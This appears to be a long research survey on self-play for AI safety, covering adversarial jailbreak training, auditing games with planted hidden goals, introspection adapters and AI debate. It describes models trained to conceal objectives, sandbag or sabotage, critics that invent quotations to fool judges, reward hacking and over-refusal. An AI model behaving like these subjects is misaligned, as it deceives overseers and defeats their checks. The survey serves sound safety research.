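*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025. A single model plays both attacker and defender, and a safety classifier scores the result. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to disguise them and harmless requests to make them look dangerous. It wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

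Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of this game. Let $r(y_A, y_D)$ be the score for a prompt $y_A$ and a response $y_D$. The defender tries to raise the score, the attacker tries to lower it, and a plain refusal scores zero. If the players reach an equilibrium in which the defender uses the strategy $\pi_D^*$, then for every prompt

$$r(y_A, \pi_D^*(y_A)) \ge 0$$

The defender can always score zero by refusing, so its score at equilibrium cannot be negative. No individual prompt can give it a negative score either, because the attacker would switch to that prompt. At equilibrium, the defender's responses are therefore safe on every possible prompt, but only as measured by the classifier. In practice, training may also stop far from equilibrium, as KataGo's did.

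AdvGame, from December 2025, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker's reward should not simply be the opposite of the defender's. Gibberish is a bad answer to any request, so an attacker with the opposite reward could win by making the defender produce it. Their attacker has to get the defender to give real help with a harmful request or avoid answering a harmless one.

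The third system, AdvGRPO, came from Microsoft in June 2026 (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*). It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR method, and gives the defender a separate reward for being helpful on harmless requests.

All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives each group's own measurements before and after training. The first results column shows how often disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded. The other two show how often the model helped with harmless requests that looked harmful, from WildJailbreak and from a test called XSTest.

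| System | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100.0% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

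The groups graded the tests differently, so changes from each model's starting score are more informative than final scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues claim that AdvGRPO beats AdvGame on XSTest, 95.6 percent to 81.2 percent, but they took AdvGame's score from Paulus and colleagues, in whose tests the model scored only 82.4 percent before training. AdvGame therefore lost about one point, while AdvGRPO lost between zero and two.

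AdvGame reduced successful attacks the most. With AdvGRPO, the stronger attacker produced a safer defender that also refused more harmless requests. Over-refusal was far worse on another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Training with AdvGame lowered the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the defender answered from 98.8 to 69.9 percent but raised its XSTest score, so a single test of over-refusal can be misleading.

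### Why attackers repeat themselves

Because an attacker is rewarded only for succeeding, it has an incentive to repeat tactics that work. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 percent of its attacks came to use a single tactic. With Self-RedTeam, which also trains the defender, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of attacks, presumably because the defender learned to resist whichever tactic had become common.

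Training against a learning defender is not enough to keep attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker still narrowed to a few strategies, and two methods for keeping a model's choice of words varied did not fix this. They suspect that this narrowing explains why their defender did worse than AdvGame's on an unfamiliar set of jailbreaks, where about 24 percent of attacks succeeded against theirs and 10 percent against AdvGame's. OpenAI's large population of defenders is one remedy, and Bullwinkel and colleagues propose another, an explicit reward for new strategies.

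### Goals a program can check and goals a rubric must judge

A program can check some attack goals directly, such as whether a secret reached the attacker's address or whether the agent deleted a folder. Other goals need a rubric, a set of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, applies to each response. For GPT-Red's jailbreak training, the rubric measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible.

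Program checks do well on the four conditions for a strong verifier. They rest on ground truth, because the simulated environment records what the agent did. New tasks are plentiful, because OpenAI turns its ordinary training tasks into attack scenarios. The checks hold up fairly well under optimisation, though not perfectly. In one of Wallace and colleagues' environments, the defender had to avoid emojis, symbols and pictograms, but the code also counted Chinese characters as violations, so the attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese. A programmer can fix such an error once somebody notices it. The checks do worst on the fourth condition, measuring what people want, because a program detects only the failures that somebody thought to define.

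Rubrics are weaker on the first two conditions. Paulus and colleagues argue that safety scores have no ground truth, because people disagree about what counts as a violation and judges apply their scales inconsistently. They therefore had their judge choose the better of two responses. When it scored each response separately instead, rewards looked better during training, but the share of successful WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5 to 30.8 percent. They suspect reward hacking, though less accurate scoring could also explain the result. Leaving the attacker untrained raised the share only to 16.6 percent, so the judging format mattered more than whether the attacker was trained.

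Developers also must keep closing loopholes in rubrics. OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing new. Bullwinkel and colleagues give their defender no reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because such answers might confuse the judge.

Liu and colleagues offer the best evidence that training against a judge can still produce real gains. Their defenders also improved when other judges scored them, and on tests where requests were labeled in advance as harmful or not. So the defenders had learned more than the quirks of one classifier, although different judges may share some mistakes.

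A rubric meets the third condition because it can score any number of new responses. Whether it measures what people want depends on who wrote the policy it is based on.

### Who decides which failures count?

The designers of each training scenario decide what the attacker may control and what counts as success, and these choices can change the results a great deal. In most scenarios in the 2025 contest, an attack had to cause a harmful action, which a program checked, and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply, which a judge scored. Attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those also left no sign in the reply, so the model's published failure rate is 8.5 percent. Users would probably still call it a failure if their agent leaked a password and then mentioned it.

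Researchers also disagree about how a defender should respond to a harmful request. Self-RedTeam rewards the defender for refusing, while AdvGame trains it to offer safe information on a related subject. No program can establish which response is right.

Fixing the scenarios in advance also limits what an attacker can find. Invalid attacks score zero, which prevents cheating but also gives GPT-Red no reward for exposing a weakness outside the scenario. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, as saying that it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" compared with a human red-teamer. His comment describes skill within a given scenario, which is all the contest measured. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never tried.

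OpenAI has therefore kept human testers. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used human experts and outside testers as well as more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for jailbreaks. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the company reproduces it, tries to block it and tests again. Once a person has identified a kind of failure, automated attackers can look for thousands of variations.

This arrangement depends on people recognising a failure. A stolen password is easy to recognise, but a model with a hidden goal may behave well in every test.

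## Can planted flaws train auditors and critics beyond human skill?

When an auditor reports that a model has no hidden goal, usually nobody can tell whether the auditor missed one. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw themselves, such as a bug in working code or a secret goal trained into a model. They can then check the findings of anyone who searches for the flaw against their own record of it.

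Training on planted flaws becomes self-play when one model plants the flaws, another finds or fixes them, and both learn from the result. Researchers have done this with bugs in code. For hidden goals and behaviours, they have mostly chosen the flaws in advance and used them to test rather than train auditors.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early critic trained on planted flaws. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI updated that critic twice, so the contractors worked against an improving critic, as a proposer does in self-play. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning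 to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that would rank highly.

The reward therefore still came from human opinion. The planted bugs made that opinion more reliable, because raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. This meets the lowest standard for exceeding humans, beating the typical reviewer, but McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform the models. The contractors often wrote short reviews or didn't know the software library involved. CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors working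 with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms.

### Self-play with bugs

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs. A team at Meta later did this in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), but to train a model to repair code rather than review it. The same model inserts and fixes the bugs. As the injector, it explores a real software project, works out how to run the tests, breaks the code and weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. As the solver, it sees the tests the injector removed and has to make them pass.

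Automatic checks reject a bug unless it makes working tests fail and every changed file contributes to the failure. If $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that fix the bug, the injector's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As in Absolute Zero, the reward favours tasks that the solver rarely completes, but here the injector also loses reward for any bug that the solver fixes more than about 56 percent of the time. Self-play training raised the model's scores on two benchmarks of real software issues by 10.4 and 7.8 points. The model also outperformed a version trained on issue descriptions and tests from people. This shows that self-play can replace some human data, but it doesn't show how the model compares with human programmers.

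This reward does not make the bugs realistic. When told only to introduce a bug, the injector converged on superficial one-line changes. Wei and colleagues therefore told it to delete larger pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history. They also turned the solver's failed repairs into new bugs, because these resemble mistakes programmers make in ordinary work.

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, measured what happens when the bug-writing model can make any edit. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 127 programming tasks, each with bugs from four sources: people, people editing a model's code, and two language models. With plain self-play, the model at first got better at repairing these bugs and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. It was still getting better at fixing its own bugs, but those had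 become less realistic.

To address this, they collected 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. In this method, called anchored self-play, the bug writer earned extra reward for edits that resembled the reference bugs, and the fixer practised on some of them. The average fix rate was 25.8 percent before training, 29.1 percent after plain self-play and 36.1 percent after anchored self-play. Even 50 reference bugs helped. However, most of the gain was on bugs written by language models. On human-written bugs, anchoring raised the fix rate only from 63.7 to 65.0 percent, a difference of about two bugs. Using only human-written references raised it to 67.5 percent, so what the model learns depends on which flaws people have already collected.

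*SWE-growth* (2026) also uses real bugs, training its injector on resolved issues and the developers' fixes. A fixed teacher model and the student both try to repair each new bug.

All these systems give the fixer a failing test or a description of what the code should do. An auditor has a harder job because it must first work out whether anything is wrong.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model, and another investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

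Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the same game 13 percent of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Four human teams are too few for a precise comparison, but these results give no reason to think the agent was better than people. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent, which may have inflated its score.

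A second Anthropic agent, designed for broad red-teaming, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also paired an automated auditor with a human reviewer. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. The auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher then reviewed the results and classified all five correctly within two hours.

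The automated auditor's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but this evidence got lost when it summarised thousands of them. The person contributed mainly by deciding which evidence mattered. Treutlein and colleagues did not test how well a person would do alone.

AuditBench makes such tests repeatable. It has 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model in four ways, giving 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses. It succeeds if another model judges that any guess matches the planted behaviour. No people took the test for comparison.

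With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, in which another model writes varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Success also depended heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest type, the agent did worse with 9 of 12 tools than with chat alone.

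Agents often had the right evidence but failed to work out what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. An interpretability tool showed the agent some of the model's internal features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. This is encouraging for self-play because reinforcement learning works well when good answers are hard to find but easy to recognise.

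### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used planted behaviours for training as well as testing. They made hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-parameter model and trained a known behaviour into each, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any copy with the adapter attached would describe its own behaviour. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

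AuditBench's agent succeeded 59 percent of the time when given the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53 percent for the next-best tool, but AuditBench's own best result was 58.0 percent, which suggests a much smaller lead. They also applied the adapter to a replica of the model with the hidden reward-model objective. Its responses then revealed 16 of 52 trained behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but never stated the objective that connected those behaviours.

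The closest thing to a human comparison comes from another auditing game, in which the planted flaw was sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. The investigating team had tried ten methods, and none reliably identified the sandbaggers. With an adapter attached, the sandbaggers described something like sandbagging in 33.0 percent of their answers, compared with 15.8 percent for other misaligned models. If one model in a hundred were a sandbagger, a single such answer would raise the probability that the model was one only to about 2 percent. Asking many questions would help. However, the adapter's descriptions did not match how these models were sandbagging, so Shenoy and colleagues counted any mention of sandbagging-like behaviour.

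In experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of categories of planted behaviour in training from one to seven raised the rate of correct self-descriptions from 20.5 to 64.4 percent on new behaviours from familiar categories. On AuditBench, the rate rose only from 1.9 percent with one category to 10.0 percent with five, then stopped improving. A self-play system that planted endless variations on familiar flaws might reach a similar plateau.

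### Explanations that an intervention can test

Interpretability offers another source of ground truth. If someone claims that a particular component affects a model's answer, researchers can change that component and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) experimented on ten pairs of models. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, had made one model in each pair safer in some respect and the other riskier. With an introspection adapter attached, both models received the same question and an answer that began "I became slightly". The researchers replaced a component's output in one model with the same component's output from the other, and measured how far this shifted the next word between "safer" and "riskier".

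The new adapter was designed to make direct use of the changes caused by fine-tuning. If it does, replacing only those changes with another model's should shift the answer towards the other model's answer. The replacement did so, and more strongly than with a standard adapter, where it sometimes had the opposite effect. The test only included pairs in which both models had described themselves correctly, so it doesn't explain why adapters make mistakes.

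Interventions can also show that an explanation is wrong or incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues calculated an "honesty" direction from the difference between a model's internal activity when answering honestly and dishonestly. Models pushed in that direction often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, when they should have become more truthful about their hidden behaviours. The auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

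Researchers can plant a concept in a model's internal activity and ask the model what it notices. Shenoy and colleagues cite experiments by the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey in which models detected and identified such concepts, though Yoshida and colleagues note that he found the ability inconsistent. These tests would suit self-play well because one model could choose interventions while another predicted their effects, and running the altered model would check every prediction with little compute. Success would show skill at predicting those effects, but an auditor with that skill might still be unable to recognise a dangerous goal.

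### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The main objection to planted flaws is that an auditor may learn to find them but miss flaws that arise naturally. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a model on a single behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and easily interpreted part of the model, which may make the flaw easier to find than one that emerged gradually. AuditBench also supports the objection, because if tools that work on one type of planted flaw fail on another, we can't assume they will work on natural flaws.

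Transfer from planted to natural flaws has been best for code. Training on planted bugs made CriticGPT better at finding ChatGPT's natural mistakes, and raters preferred its critiques of these mistakes to human critiques 63 percent of the time. A person had already caught the natural mistakes in this test, so the test could not show whether CriticGPT finds bugs that people miss.

A second experiment did look for missed errors. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who read its critique agreed that the problem was serious 24 percent of the time. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they found a serious problem 6 percent of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and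 a persuasive critique may have influenced the reviewers. Still, CriticGPT evidently found some real errors that people had overlooked.

Evidence about hidden behaviours is weaker. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, including what the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This shows that an agent tested on planted flaws can find natural ones, but not how many it missed. To imitate natural flaws more closely, Shenoy and colleagues planted behaviours before they trained the adapter, so that the behaviours were already part of the original model. The adapter revealed them in 8 to 10 percent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 percent when the researchers planted the same behaviours afterwards.

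Yoshida and colleagues downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes, rather than planting flaws themselves. They measured how each model's responses to harmful requests differed from the original model's, and used these measurements as the answer key for training adapters. When both the model and the type of harm were new, their best adapter correctly classified models from one family as having become safer, riskier or neither 56.3 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer from training would have been correct 48.4 percent of the time. For the other family, the figures were 51.9 and 51.0 percent. The approach provides realistic flaws, but only of kinds that an existing test can measure.

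Anchoring could help here as it did with code, by rewarding the planter for flaws that a classifier cannot tell apart from natural ones. Programmers have large archives of real bugs for this purpose, but auditors have far fewer examples of hidden goals that arose naturally, and all of those were detected by somebody.

### How planted flaws score on the four conditions

| Task | Rests on ground truth | Holds up under optimisation | Scores unlimited new tasks | Measures what is wanted |
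|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing planted bugs | Yes, if the tests are sound | As far as the tests reach | Yes | Repair of similar bugs |
| Identifying planted behaviours | Yes, but the key omits other flaws | Not if extra guesses are free | Yes, at a high cost | Detection of similar behaviours |
| Predicting an intervention's effect | Yes | Probably | Yes | Knowledge of that effect |

AuditBench's scoring would make a poor training reward because an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right. An agent could learn to list common flaws without investigating, or to make guesses vague enough for the grading model to accept. McAleese and colleagues saw a similar incentive in code review, where critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also reported more bugs that did not exist. A better training setup would penalise false alarms and include models with no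 planted flaw, as Treutlein and colleagues did in their test.

Penalising false alarms creates a different problem, because the answer key lists only the flaws that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may have flaws of its own, and an auditor that found one would be penalised for a correct finding. To avoid this, someone would have to check unexpected findings separately. That is easy when the finding is a recorded conversation in which the model deletes a safety monitor's rules, but it may not be when the finding is a claim about the model's hidden goals.

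The work needed to plant hidden behaviours also limits self-play. An injector can break a program with one edit, but planting a behaviour in AuditBench took 6,000 example conversations or 40,000 synthetic documents, and then more training to stop the model from confessing. The researchers then had to confirm that each model showed the behaviour. A planter that learned from an auditor's successes would have to repeat this work for every new flaw, unless researchers found a much easier way to change what a model does.

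## Can debate let a weak judge supervise stronger models?

Training an auditor on planted flaws requires someone who knows where the flaws are. For many questions about an AI system's work, such as whether its research plan is sound, nobody has an answer key. Debate trains models on such questions using a judge who couldn't answer them alone. Two models argue, the judge picks a winner, and reinforcement learning makes both models better at winning.

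### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a form of self-play. In the simplest version:

1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss.

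Irving and colleagues compared debate to Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can have a second copy of AlphaZero play its best reply and let the two copies finish the game. Anyone can then count the score. In debate, a judge decides the winner instead of the rules of Go, and the judge can make mistakes.

The proposal therefore assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know either point in advance. If every false claim has a rebuttal that the judge can follow, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

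Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent with six pixels chosen in debate. When the lying debater didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, accuracy with debate was only 74.4 percent. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't falsify them, whereas a debater using language can make things up.

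### What debate could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues also worked out which questions a limited judge could settle if both debaters played perfectly. A judge who can only check proposed solutions can settle the problems in NP, the class that Wentworth and Christiano argued about. Adding a reply from an opponent extends this to questions of the form

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y)$$

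This means that, for question $q$, Alice can make a statement $x$ that makes the judge $H$ side with her whatever reply $y$ Bob gives. With more rounds, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation takes impractically long.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and her opponent Bob picks out a wrong one. She then splits that half, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

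This result assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by making an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and says that each interval contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose.

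Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier experiments. These arguments are a problem for Christiano's reply to Wentworth. Christiano said a person only needs to confirm flaws that an AI system points out, but no system can point out the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing. Self-play needs this property because it rewards whatever wins. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which loses much of the benefit of a short debate.

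### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' alternative doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. She earns reward if Bob's later probabilities contradict his earlier ones in the direction she predicted. At the last level, a person judges a simple claim, and Alice's reward is

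$$a\,(h - p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability, $h$ is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 if not, and $a$ is 1 if Alice called the probability too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. Bob's reward is the opposite.

In the example of the large number, Bob can give each of 100 intervals a 1 percent chance of containing the smaller factor while still claiming that one of them does. If Alice can't find the factor either, her bets against him break even on average. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low payoff without using much more computing than the prover, when each level has few subclaims. Each additional subclaim per level multiplies their bound on the estimator's computing by more than eight.

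An honest prover can also win, but only if she can find a stable argument. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof whose 100 steps must all hold has a $\rho$ of 100, because a 1 percent doubt about each step could add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. Bob can defeat even a correct proof of this kind by expressing slight doubt about every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

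The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The corrected guarantee can be very small. For example, with a $\rho$ of 4 and a depth of five, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/4,096, while the final human judgment alone can be worth up to 1. A difference that small might be hard to detect in training.

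Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train models on this protocol, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. The estimator's probabilities never became reliably better, and the prover hardly changed. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what reinforcement learning can learn. But their provers often wrote subclaims unrelated to the original claim, their debates were shallow, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The experiment shows that small models can't yet carry out this protocol, which is weak evidence about larger ones.

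### Training against a frozen judge

Training on simpler forms of debate has gone better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to win could make a judge more accurate. Its debaters answered questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, so they could help just by quoting the right passage.

The strongest evidence so far comes from the DeepMind experiment in which a model learned to impersonate its judge. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could prevent this kind of reward hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. Before training, the judge was slightly better at the mathematics problems, but the trained model soon overtook it.

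One round of debate runs as follows:

1. The model, as Alice, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, as Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is $1 - r$. With six votes out of eight, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
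5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer with Bob than without him. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. RLVR reached 77.3 percent, so adding Bob closed 45 percent of the gap (the PGR mentioned earlier).

Two percentage points is a modest gain, and the ceiling comes from a single training run. But the PGR compares the methods at their peak accuracy, which a developer can identify only by knowing the correct answers. After peaking, accuracy held steady under debate but fell under ordinary RLAIF. A developer without an answer key could easily train for too long, so the PGR probably understates debate's practical advantage.

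In early trials, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, and Bob won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long responses. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding the limit. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking, meaning winning by exploiting the judge's errors, unless developers restrict the players. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

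Even with the limit, Bob rarely conceded by late in training. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more by attacking them. Some of his critiques identified real gaps, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem. Alice's incentives also overrode her instructions, but with a better result. When Kenton and colleagues told her to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore this and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more votes.

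They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. Her replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics, so the extra round didn't make either player honest.

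### Does the critic need to learn too?

The critic caused more harm in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. The debaters' solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems were easy for the starting model, so it had little to learn about mathematics or criticism. Wells and colleagues had also limited how much the model could reason.

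Solutions could improve even while the judge got worse, because training usually compares attempts at the same problem with one another. A critic that attacks everything lowers the reward for every solution, but the solver can still learn as long as correct solutions win more votes than incorrect ones. The judge's verdicts would be a poor guide, though, for deciding which solutions to trust.

Researchers also disagree about whether debate needs self-play to work. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn gave no improvement over ordinary RLAIF, and they concluded that training both players is essential. They also cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by generating several attempts and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy in that setup, but optimising the critic as well added little. Choosing among a fixed model's attempts can't produce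 tactics that the model would almost never try, so a fixed critic may be enough against this kind of selection but not against reinforcement learning.

Two further tests by Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge limits how much a critic can contribute. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him directly for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

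### When a critic helps an untrained judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the judge's role without training any models. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model proposes an answer and argues for it unopposed. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge.

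Debate made judges clearly more accurate in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. In those three, the improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which is the more harmful kind of error in training. Their false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. In one of those, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the reviewed correct verdicts from consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 percent of those from debate, where it had started to summarise what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Their June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*,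 adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge must be above some threshold of capability.

Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds after the first critique made almost no difference, but letting Alice reply helped in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge. This may be because Elasky and colleagues' critics weren't trained to fool the judge, so there was less for a reply to correct.

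### Debate with human judges

Debate has to work with human judges, or with models that stand in for them. Irving and colleagues worried that a human judge who already believes a falsehood might keep believing it whatever the opposing debater says. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

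Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, in which one model argued for an assigned answer that might be false, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started unusually low for a choice between two statements, so some of its gain may be a return towards the 50 percent expected from guessing. However, accuracy also rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in another group that read debates before discussing them. That change wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests the benefit is real.

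Even so, people were wrong about four times in ten after reading a debate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent, while group discussion did not improve accuracy. Confident judgments were more reliable, and those made with at least 75 percent confidence were correct 74 percent of the time.

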